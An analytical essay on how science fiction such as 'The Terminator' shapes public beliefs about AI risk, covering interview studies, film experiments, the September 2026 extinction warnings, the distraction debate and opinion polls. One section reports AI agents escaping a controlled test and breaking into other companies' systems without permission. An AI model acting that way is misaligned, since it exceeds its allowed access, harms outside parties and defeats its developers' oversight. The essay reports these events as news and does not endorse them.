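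The students also imagined more change in their bad futures, where machines had overturned the whole social order, than in their good ones, where people lived much as they do now but with better appliances. Vicsek and Pinter worry that people who can't describe a future they want will argue only about what to prevent. They recommend backcasting, in which a group agrees on a desirable future and then works backwards to the steps that would lead there. They also mention a competition for stories about a good world in 2045, run by the Future of Life Institute, the group behind *Slaughterbots*. No one has yet tested whether either idea narrows the gap among the wider public.

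### Familiar but not expected

Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction without being asked. Eight said it had not influenced them, but seven of them had also brought it up. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people who feel unaffected by science fiction may still draw on it.

A more cautious reading of the same figures is that mentioning a film is weak evidence of whether a student felt influenced by films. If seven of the eight who denied any influence mentioned science fiction, then so did 43 of the other 52. Those shares, 88% and 83%, are practically the same with numbers this small. Mentioning a film may also be weak evidence of actual influence, because anyone asked to describe a terrible future with robots has a good reason to choose *The Terminator*, which the interviewer is sure to know.

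Students could also know a plot without having watched the film. "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it," one man said. A woman who never watched science fiction had picked up the idea of a takeover from other people and from jokes on the internet. A survey that compares people who have seen the films with people who haven't will miss this kind of influence.

Few students expected the films to come true. Six said that science fiction was entirely unrealistic, and only two thought it highly realistic. Most of the others believed that films took a real problem and exaggerated it. One said the stories had "a little bit of truth in them" but were "terribly amplified". Several pointed out that writers need a conflict to keep people watching. A poll that recorded only first answers might have counted the woman who had answered "Like the Matrix!" as expecting that future, but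 she also said that *The Matrix* and *Blade Runner* were the first things she thought of, and that on reflection she didn't think the future would be like that.

Her answer fits poorly with a simple account of availability. These students could picture a robot war far more easily than a good future, yet they generally thought that robots helping around the house were more achievable. They may have realised that the war came to mind because of films, and allowed for that. But the films could still have raised their estimate of its likelihood from almost nothing to low. The interviews can't rule this out, since Vicsek and Pinter report no numerical estimates and had no comparison group unfamiliar with the films.

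The small number of believers is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the 60 students had been a random sample of a larger group, finding two believers would be compatible with a true share of up to about 11%. Some students may also have been too embarrassed to tell a university researcher that they expected events like those in *The Terminator*.

### A takeover in two hundred years

Students who thought very bad futures were partly possible usually placed them 100 to 200 years away. Vicsek and Pinter call this temporal distancing. It lets a person accept that machines might take over one day without worrying about it now. They cite psychological research suggesting that distant threats motivate people less to act, though they did not measure their own students' motivation.

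The interview may have influenced the dates students gave, because interviewers asked for visions of the next 50 to 100 years. A student who thought a takeover possible, but not within that period, would naturally have given a later date. The exact dates probably matter less than the students' belief that a takeover won't happen in their lifetimes.

Distancing makes it hard to say whether these students reject the idea of a takeover. In *AI 2027*, nearly everyone dies in 2030. A student who expects machines to take over in 200 years disagrees with that scenario mainly about timing, and could change their mind quickly if AI seemed to be arriving sooner. A student who thinks a screenwriter invented the whole idea would need a different argument to be persuaded. Both would give the same answer in a survey about the next ten years.

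A few students found the films' portrayal of AI so relentlessly negative that they became more positive about AI themselves, which Vicsek and Pinter call a boomerang effect. This doesn't fit the usual complaint that frightening films make people afraid of AI. Vicsek and Pinter don't say how many students felt this way, and these students might have found the films annoying because they already liked AI.

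Vicsek and Pinter also suggest that people may dismiss real concerns about AI *because* they resemble the plot of a film. Vice President Vance did something similar when he answered fears about AI by rejecting Skynet. But their suggestion is a reasonable guess and not a finding, because the interviewers didn't show anyone a real warning and record the response.

### After ChatGPT

The students interviewed in the first round, in 2021 and 2022, had little experience of AI. Several had used only assistants such as Siri, which they didn't regard as real AI, and films were often their main source of ideas about the future. They often assumed that AI would not produce real art for a long time, if ever. By the second round, many students had used ChatGPT or Midjourney, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions. They talked more about what AI products could do, and about misinformation,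 lost jobs and unfair automated decisions. The earlier assumption about art had largely disappeared, and some students worried that AI was already taking over creative work.

After using a chatbot, some interviewees found the films more plausible because the program could already hold a fluent conversation, and they wondered what would come next. Others realized from using AI how much the films exaggerated. Vicsek and Pinter conclude that, overall, personal experience had weakened the films' influence.

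This is probably right, but the evidence is thin. The article gives no separate counts for the two rounds, so readers can't tell how much references to films fell. The two rounds also involved different people, and news coverage of AI had grown enormously between them, including coverage of the 2023 statement on extinction risk. A student in 2024 could have been talking about misinformation because of the news rather than because of any experience with ChatGPT.

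If direct experience with AI leads people to think about jobs and unfair decisions, critics who worry about present harms may not need new films to draw attention to those subjects. Researchers who worry about extinction would see a drawback in this shift, because people learn little from using today's chatbots about what a far more capable system might do.

All 60 students were young, educated and living in a capital city. Vicsek and Pinter note that earlier research found less fear of AI among younger and better-educated people. Hollywood dominates science fiction in Hungary, and no student mentioned a Hungarian work, so the results may apply to other countries that watch the same films, but perhaps not to Japan, which has its own robot stories. The interviews revealed distinctions in the students' reasoning that most surveys miss. But they can't show how common each kind of reasoning is,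 or what the students would have believed if they had never heard of *The Terminator*.

### A film about a helpful robot

An experiment can at least measure the effect of watching one more film. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned students to watch one of two full-length films from 2012. In *Robot and Frank*, an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia befriends the humanlike robot that looks after him. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which doesn't involve robots, three journalists investigate a man who claims to have invented a time machine. The films were similar in length and had the same rating on IMDb. After the researchers excluded people who had missed the follow-up or already knew of one of the films, 56 students remained, 29 in the robot group and 27 in the other.

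The students answered questions straight after the film and again online about 16 days later. Three sets of questions covered how clear an idea they had of robots that help old people, how well such robots fitted their own principles, and whether they would use one for themselves or a relative. All answers were on scales from 1 to 5.

*Robot and Frank* made the idea much clearer. Its viewers scored a full point higher than the others on the clarity scale, or about 1.2 standard deviations, and the difference was still 0.97 points at the follow-up. This is a very large effect for a single film, but not a very surprising one, because one of the statements was that the student could name several chores a robot could do for old people, and the film had just shown a robot doing them. The students rated their own understanding, so the result doesn't show that it was correct.

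Students who watched the film were not significantly more willing to use a robot. The difference between the groups was 0.16 points straight after the film and 0.12 at the follow-up. Because there were so few students, the 95% confidence interval for the difference straight after the film is wide, from about −0.3 to 0.65. The film could have slightly reduced willingness or raised it by more than half a point.

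Appel and colleagues nevertheless found an indirect link between the film and acceptance. Students with a clearer idea of the robots tended to feel that robots suited their principles, and those who felt this were more willing to use one. Multiplying the three steps together gives the size of the link:

1.00 × 0.38 × 0.79 ≈ 0.30

The first number is the film's effect on clarity. The second is how much the sense of fit rises with each extra point of clarity, and the third is how much willingness rises with each extra point of fit. The product was 0.32 at the follow-up. Both were statistically significant.

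Only the first step is experimental, because the researchers could assign the film but not a clear idea of robots or a feeling that robots suited the viewer. People who already liked robots may have scored highly on all the later questions. The overall difference in willingness was only about half the size of the indirect link, so something else, or chance, must have partly offset that link. Appel and colleagues suggest that a clearer picture of a robot may also put some people off.

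This lends some support to the idea behind the imagination gap. A film can give people a concrete picture of a technology, even a friendly one, and that picture can last at least two weeks. The students found the two films equally absorbing, and how absorbed they were did not affect the results, although 56 people are too few to rule out a modest role for narrative transportation. Appel and colleagues warn that a film in which human arrogance creates a dangerous machine might have had a more negative effect. They didn't test one, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about *The Terminator*.

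The study didn't measure what people expect to happen either, because its questionnaire stated that humanlike service robots would be widely used within a few years and didn't ask anyone to judge whether that was true. Appel and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people used details from a fantastic story to answer questions about the real world, but less often than details from a story in a familiar setting. People seem to separate invented worlds from the real one, as most of the Budapest students said they did, but not completely.

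### Dystopian fiction and rebellion

A story can also change what people think is right. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) reports three experiments on dystopian fiction in the United States. None of the stories involved AI. In *The Hunger Games*, a government forces children to fight to the death on television, and a girl named Katniss inspires a rebellion. In *Divergent*, a city sorts its sixteen-year-olds into five factions, and the heroine must hide that she fits more than one.

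People in the story groups read about 1,700 words from the start of the novel and watched 16 to 18 minutes of clips from the films. In the first experiment, 272 adults recruited online received *The Hunger Games*, *Divergent* or nothing before answering the questions. The second had 408 students from 28 colleges, and the third group watched violent scenes from the *Fast & Furious* films. In the last experiment, 293 students at one university received *The Hunger Games*, real news about violent protests in Thailand, or nothing.

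Jones and Paris then asked how far various actions were justified against a government that people see as unjust. Respondents moved a slider from 0 (never justifiable) to 100 (always justifiable). These are the average answers from all three experiments together, for the 550 people who had received either *The Hunger Games* or nothing and answered every item:

| Action | Nothing | *The Hunger Games* | Difference |
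|---|---|---|---|
| Civil disobedience | 74 | 73 | −1 |
| Damaging property | 28 | 34 | +6 |
| Cyberattacks | 30 | 34 | +5 |
| Violent protest | 21 | 27 | +6 |
| Armed rebellion | 20 | 27 | +7 |

The cyberattack figures don't add up exactly because of rounding. All the differences except the first were statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for armed rebellion runs from about 3 to 11 points. These are points on a slider, so a 7-point rise doesn't mean that 7% more people supported rebellion. Even after the story, the average answer was much closer to "never" than to "always".

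The effect did not come simply from watching violence. In their summary for Good Authority, the two researchers report that the *Fast & Furious* clips had no significant effect and the Thai news had little. They also say that fiction can sometimes be more powerful than real events, but the evidence for this is weaker. In the third experiment, *The Hunger Games* group rated violent protest 7 points higher than the news group did, but only 5 points higher than the group that received nothing, a difference that could be due to chance. The news group scored slightly below the group that received nothing, which made the story look more powerful by comparison. The news also consisted of separate reports with no heroine or ending, so being true was not the only way it differed from the story.

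Only two of the 973 people asked at the end correctly guessed a hypothesis, so it is unlikely that many were trying to give the expected answer. But Jones and Paris asked their questions in the same session as the story and report no follow-up, so we can't tell whether the change lasted until the next day. They thought it very unlikely that dystopian fiction alone would lead anyone to violence.

People who knew *The Hunger Games* before the experiment already rated violent action about 8 points more justifiable than other people did, or 6 points after adjusting for age and sex. Rebellious people may have sought out the series, so this doesn't show that it had changed them. But the clips and text affected them about as much as newcomers, or perhaps slightly more, though that comparison is imprecise. This is mildly encouraging for experiments on *The Terminator*, because it suggests that one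 more exposure can still affect people who know the plot.

In the third experiment, people rated how they had felt during the clips from 0 (not at all) to 1 (extremely). Those who watched *The Hunger Games* averaged 0.47 for upset and 0.45 for inspired, but only 0.19 for afraid. A dark story can apparently change an attitude without causing much fear. Jones and Paris also found no evidence that dark fiction made people trust politicians less or feel politically powerless, effects that many of its critics had assumed. Like *The Hunger Games*, the films about Skynet have a heroine and a resistance, so a viewer could leave them feeling more defiant than afraid.

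### Imagining, expecting and approving

The Budapest students could imagine a robot war but did not expect one. *Robot and Frank* gave viewers a clearer picture of a care robot but did not reliably make them want one. Readers of *The Hunger Games* became a little more willing to justify rebellion, but researchers did not ask whether they now thought a government like the one in the story was more likely. A film can therefore change what people imagine or approve of without changing what they expect.

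A survey of 1,015 American adults in February 2024 supports the same conclusion. It asked about two technologies that don't exist, one for copying human minds into computers and one for making other planets habitable. Each step up a four-step scale of science fiction viewing was associated with more support for both, by about 0.23 standard deviations for copying minds and about 0.13 for changing planets. Viewing was less strongly linked to expecting that anyone would develop the technology for changing planets (about 0.08), and had no significant overall link to expecting the same for copying minds. People who followed science news were more likely to expect both. These are all only correlations.

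In that survey, science fiction was associated with enthusiasm, whereas in Young and Carpenter's study the most devoted viewers were more opposed to autonomous weapons. In the survey by Nader and colleagues, Americans who found AI in entertainment realistic were also more optimistic about AI. A film about a kind robot, a film about a war and a film about a new planet may each affect opinion differently, so it makes little sense to ask about the effect of science fiction as a whole.

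None of this research measures belief in extinction. Appel and colleagues asked about robots that care for old people, and Jones and Paris asked about governments. The Budapest interviews came closest, because students discussed takeovers and said what they expected. But the interviewers asked for a very negative future and let each student decide what that meant. Being ruled, made useless or killed by robots all counted as answers, and only the last could mean extinction.

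Asking people directly how likely AI is to kill everyone would only partly solve the problem. A student who answers "very unlikely" may have considered a system that harms people while pursuing some other goal, and decided that nobody will build one. Or the student may have pictured metal skeletons and answered that way because they come from a film. Researchers would also need to ask what people had in mind, and then see whether those who pictured a film changed their answer after hearing the argument without the robots.

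## The extinction warnings of September 2026 and the dispute over distraction

In the summer of 2026, AI agents got into outside computer systems without permission several times. In the best-known case, OpenAI agents escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company. Neither company knew at first, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, left Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". He added that the people building AI sincerely thought it could kill everyone before the decade was over. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%. On 9 September Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his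 work on AI, told the BBC's *Newsnight* that this figure was "not unreasonable". The presenter replied "Wow. Oh my god," as the science writer Philip Ball recounts in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*. Within days, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower AI development, and the subject was all over the news.

Ball found the reaction strange because researchers and philosophers had been saying such things for years. He suggested that Coxon's posts were the last straw for people already uneasy about how fast AI was changing their lives.

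### What commentators used the films for

Some commentators brought up *The Terminator* to make the warnings look silly. The Los Angeles Times column *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) introduces the fear as the latest version of a scenario "once chiefly identified with the Terminator movies", and soon tells everyone to get a grip. Vice President Vance used Skynet in much the same way that month.

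The column's better argument doesn't depend on the film. The column quotes Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND, who calls extinction forecasts "prophecies" because they all depend on untestable assumptions. In 2025 he and his colleagues examined whether nuclear weapons, pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate could wipe out humanity. They could not rule it out, but they found that all three would require human action and that anyone attempting it would face serious obstacles. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that a superior intelligence might use a method nobody has thought of, but Vermeer could fairly call that another untestable assumption.

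Others used the film to explain the warning. *Will AI Kill Us All?*, in The American Conservative, starts from scepticism, as its writer grew up expecting a nuclear war and had since heard many predictions of doom. He asked an AI system how AI could plausibly cause human extinction, and found some of its ideas "scarily plausible". He explains that machines would not need to hate people, who would simply be in the way, like ants on a building site. Near the end he says that Terminators from the future are not hunting us yet, but that there is plenty to worry about. The article uses the film to show what the danger is not, and also gives readers a fairly accurate version of the extinction argument.

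He also asks worried scientists to be much more specific about the dangers they see. The request is reasonable but hard to meet honestly, because a detailed scenario would probably persuade more readers, as Tversky and Kahneman's study of forecasters suggests, but would be less likely to happen than the general danger it illustrates.

A third use is to say that the film is coming true. Most of the people who reported this reaction in September were rejecting it. The *Los Angeles Times* columnist attributed it to a panicking public but named nobody who said it, and Vance attributed it to "many Americans". Coxon and Hubinger don't mention a film in any of the remarks quoted above. Human Rights Watch said this more openly in its 2014 headline on killer robots, but that was about weapons, not extinction.

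Ball argues that AI companies have exploited "a long cultural history of narratives about 'intelligent machines'" and cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions are dangerous because they are so brilliant. The *Los Angeles Times* columnist has a similar suspicion about a leaked prospectus in which Anthropic warned investors that its work could pose existential risks, and calls the warning possible "doom-bragging". But the columnist also offers a more ordinary explanation, that leaving the danger out would have looked odd because Amodei had already talked about it in public.

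The magazine that published Ball's essay described AI doom in its summary as a story "imposed by the AI industry itself". That is hard to accept, because Ball's own list of earlier warnings includes Nick Bostrom, Stephen Hawking, Yudkowsky and Soares, none of whom ran an AI company. Coxon had also just left the firm he was supposedly advertising. Ball is more convincing when he says that interviewers rarely asked where the estimates came from. The 10% figure, for example, was one researcher's judgement, although it sounds like a measurement.

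The public was less suspicious than Ball. The Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet reported in *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor* that, in a Politico poll of 2,064 American adults from 13 to 15 September, about half thought AI executives sincerely believed their warnings, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Executives could believe their warnings and also welcome the publicity.

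Salon suggested that a person's position on AI might depend on how deeply they had internalised *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. This is roughly the cultivation hypothesis. It could be true, but no published study appears to have tested it on belief in extinction.

### Software that left its test

The summer's events didn't look much like the films people were naming. The agents were programs that companies were testing, not robots fighting a war, and people had made decisions that let them out. According to the *Los Angeles Times* column, OpenAI had disabled safeguards that would have prevented the hack, to see what would happen, and other break-ins apparently occurred because staff had left systems running unattended.

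If a company finds out only later that its software has broken into someone else's computers, it wasn't controlling the software at the time, even if the break-in was entirely its own fault. The columnist's conclusion that the agents are "still under their handlers' control" therefore doesn't follow. The extinction argument that worries researchers also holds the developers responsible, so showing that people were to blame counts only against the Hollywood version, in which the machine is the villain.

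Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute objected to the language of the coverage, which described "rogue agents who escape from their cages" and then scheme together as a swarm. She blamed the people who had failed to build safe tests. Such language can evoke a robot uprising without mentioning a film. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on describing AI as if it were human, says that this language may make hypothetical minds feel vivid, but that nobody has yet established how much difference it makes.

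*WarGames* probably prepared its audience best for the summer of 2026. In the film, a game spills into the real world, and officials are largely to blame. However, its hero hacks in from outside, while the agents of 2026 escaped. *AI 2027* has a closer setting, a company that tests its own systems, finds worrying behaviour and fears falling behind a rival. Even *R.U.R.* has managers who keep the factory open because customers won't accept a halt in production.

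Most people know *The Terminator* better than any of these. The 1991 sequel explains how the military came to hand Skynet control, which would also have been useful preparation, but the explanation takes up only a few lines of dialogue. These comparisons are based only on plots, and nobody appears to have asked readers which story the news brought to mind.

### The distraction charge

Many critics thought the warnings did harm, whether or not they resembled a film, because they drew attention away from damage AI was already doing. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, told *Wired* that the truly existential dangers were autonomous weapons in current wars, a climate crisis that technology companies could make worse, and bosses who use AI as an excuse to get rid of workers. In the passage Salon quotes, she says the "machine-god narrative" is "meant to distract us from these".

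The charge is more convincing without "meant to", a claim about motives that outsiders can rarely establish. Newspapers have limited space, and legislatures and regulators have limited time. Extinction is a gripping subject that needs little background, while biased decisions about loans or welfare are technical and affect one person at a time. So editors choose extinction, legislators respond to the editors, and experts and funders follow. AI companies benefit even if they planned none of it, because rules for a future superintelligence cost them less today than rules for the products they already sell. The harm would be real even if everyone involved were sincere and the public stayed as worried about bias as before.

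*Expert views about missing AI narratives* quotes an academic who said that writers such as Bostrom have produced "wonderful stories" about superintelligence. The stories make superintelligence easy to talk about, but the academic said this ease doesn't show "where the greatest risk lies". This is the availability heuristic, in which people judge a risk by how easily it comes to mind, applied to a whole public debate.

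*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, an article on AI and the global South, argues that wealthy countries can concentrate on future suffering while ignoring the suffering of people elsewhere. It also reports that Britain's House of Lords thought fears for human existence were exaggerated and should not distract policymakers from nearer problems such as cyberattacks and disinformation. The Lords thought catastrophe was less likely, but said that nobody could rule it out.

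The *Los Angeles Times* columnist gives a much grimmer example of present harm. During the war with Iran, American forces bombed a primary school and killed as many as 180 people, most of them girls. The columnist says the military had relied on AI to identify the school as a target.

One reply is that concern about AI may not be a fixed quantity. Someone who starts reading about AI because of an extinction warning may go on to read about biased algorithms, and the same law can sometimes address both kinds of concern. President Biden's 2023 order, for example, covered fake images as well as safety tests on advanced systems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post, takes this view and says that people should assume claims of distraction are false unless someone shows otherwise. That assumption favors the post's own side by placing the burden of proof on its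 opponents. Attention to two subjects can grow together, but a parliamentary committee with limited time has to choose between them.

### An experiment with headlines

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of the charge in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 participants in the United States. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in Britain, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi recruited the participants through the survey platform Prolific and balanced the samples for gender and political ideology.

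In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about AI's present harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' reading would differ in topic but not in style.

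Participants then rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a problem (*capability*), how likely the problem was to happen within ten years (*likelihood*), and how significant it would be if it did (*impact*). The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed these ratings.

| What people rated | Scale | Experiment | Change | P-value | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
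| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1–5 | First | +0.28 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| | 1–5 | Third | +0.25 | below 0.005 | 0.01 |
| | 1–10 | Third | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | First | +0.18 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| | 1–5 | Third | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | 1–10 | Third | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | Second | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
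| | 1–10 | Third | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | Second | −0.42 | below 0.005 | 0.051 |
| | 1–10 | Third | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses. If none of them were true, testing each at the usual 5% level would still produce three or four false alarms (69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5).

If talk of extinction distracted people from present harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen. Of the seven changes in these ratings in the table, six were increases, mostly too small to distinguish from chance, and one was a decrease.

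The fall in the second experiment is the study's best evidence for distraction, but after correction it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The third experiment did not reproduce the fall. Its result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a large effect on Americans looks unlikely. The difference between the experiments might be due to chance, or to the fact that half of the participants in the second were British.

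In the third experiment, people also rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe, whatever they had read. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising if they took catastrophe to mean human extinction. Some may have pictured a smaller disaster, or given catastrophe a lower impact rating because they didn't expect it to happen.

The firmest result is that people rated AI's capabilities about a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question mixed several ideas, and the article gives no figure for whether the headlines made a catastrophe within ten years seem likelier. Like the students in Budapest, readers may have found a catastrophe easier to imagine without expecting one.

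Hoes used the phrase "sci-fi doom" when she announced the findings. The blog post on complements called the phrase inappropriate, but pointed out that any bias it revealed was against the result she found.

### What the headlines could not test

Participants read five headlines in one sitting, which is very different from weeks of coverage. The control group read nothing, so the extinction headlines didn't replace any other news. An editor who runs an extinction story may drop one about welfare algorithms, and readers then don't develop whatever concern the dropped story would have caused.

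The study also measured individuals, while the strongest form of the distraction charge is about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* makes this point and contrasts the experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas make documented harms less visible. Hoes also qualified her conclusion, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

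Researchers could count the hearings, bills, grants and front-page stories about present harms before and after 8 September 2026. The summer's hacks would complicate the comparison because they gave legislators a separate reason to change the subject.

### Polls before and after September

Three American polls seem to show fear of extinction rising steeply during 2026.

| Poll | Date | Who answered | Answer counted | Share |
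|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June | 3,008 registered voters | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| Politico | 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, or the risk is significant or moderate | 63% |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | Adults | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

The questions differ too much to support that conclusion. Someone who agreed with Hubinger's figure of a little over 10% could say that extinction was not likely, that the risk was moderate and that they were very concerned. They would count towards the second and third totals but not the first, without having changed their mind.

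Voters in the June poll, which Jain (2026) presented in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, also named their two most important issues, and only 6% included AI. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI. Only about 2% both thought extinction likely and named AI, so most voters who named AI did not call extinction likely.

The headline of Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) presented the Politico result as fear. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) gives the separate answers: 17% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The 17% were far more pessimistic than Hubinger. Across the six countries polled, an average of 12% said destruction was almost certain, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026).

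In Britain, YouGov (2026) used more literal wording on 10 September, asking whether AI "ending all human life" was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect". The first phrase clearly means that everyone dies, but "realistic" could mean either possible or probable.

Repeated questions are a better guide to change. The share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September. The September poll had 1,277 respondents. If August's was the same size, the margin on the difference is

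1.96 × √(0.39 × 0.61 / 1,277 + 0.36 × 0.64 / 1,277) ≈ 0.04

or about four points, so the rise could be chance. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 53% expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. By 8 October, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), but someone could think so because of jobs or electricity bills.

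The Quinnipiac poll is also relevant to the dispute over distraction. After three weeks of extinction coverage, 52% of respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous agents. Concern about human misuse clearly remained, but there is no earlier answer to the same question to show whether it had fallen.

In an Opinium poll, almost one in four Britons said they were using AI less or not at all because of the extinction warnings, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. Most of them had only cut down, and the poll relied on their own explanations for the change.

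### Films, news and party

None of these polls can separate the influence of films from that of news. *The Terminator* was as familiar in August as in September, so it can't by itself explain a change between those months. But it could have raised the level of fear long before the polls, or made the September news more alarming to people who knew the plot. Comparing viewers with non-viewers wouldn't isolate the film's effect, since the two groups differ in other ways.

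In 2023, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. Both groups had grown up with the same films, so films alone don't explain the gap well. Conservatives may have followed President Trump, who called the AI apocalypse a hoax, and liberals may have come to distrust the AI companies. Because the comparison covers three years, it can't isolate the effect of the September warnings.

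Pollsters would struggle to separate fear caused by news from fear caused by films, even if they asked people where their fears came from, because people encounter the two together. Someone who reads about a real hack under a picture of the Terminator may not know whether the news or the film frightened them.
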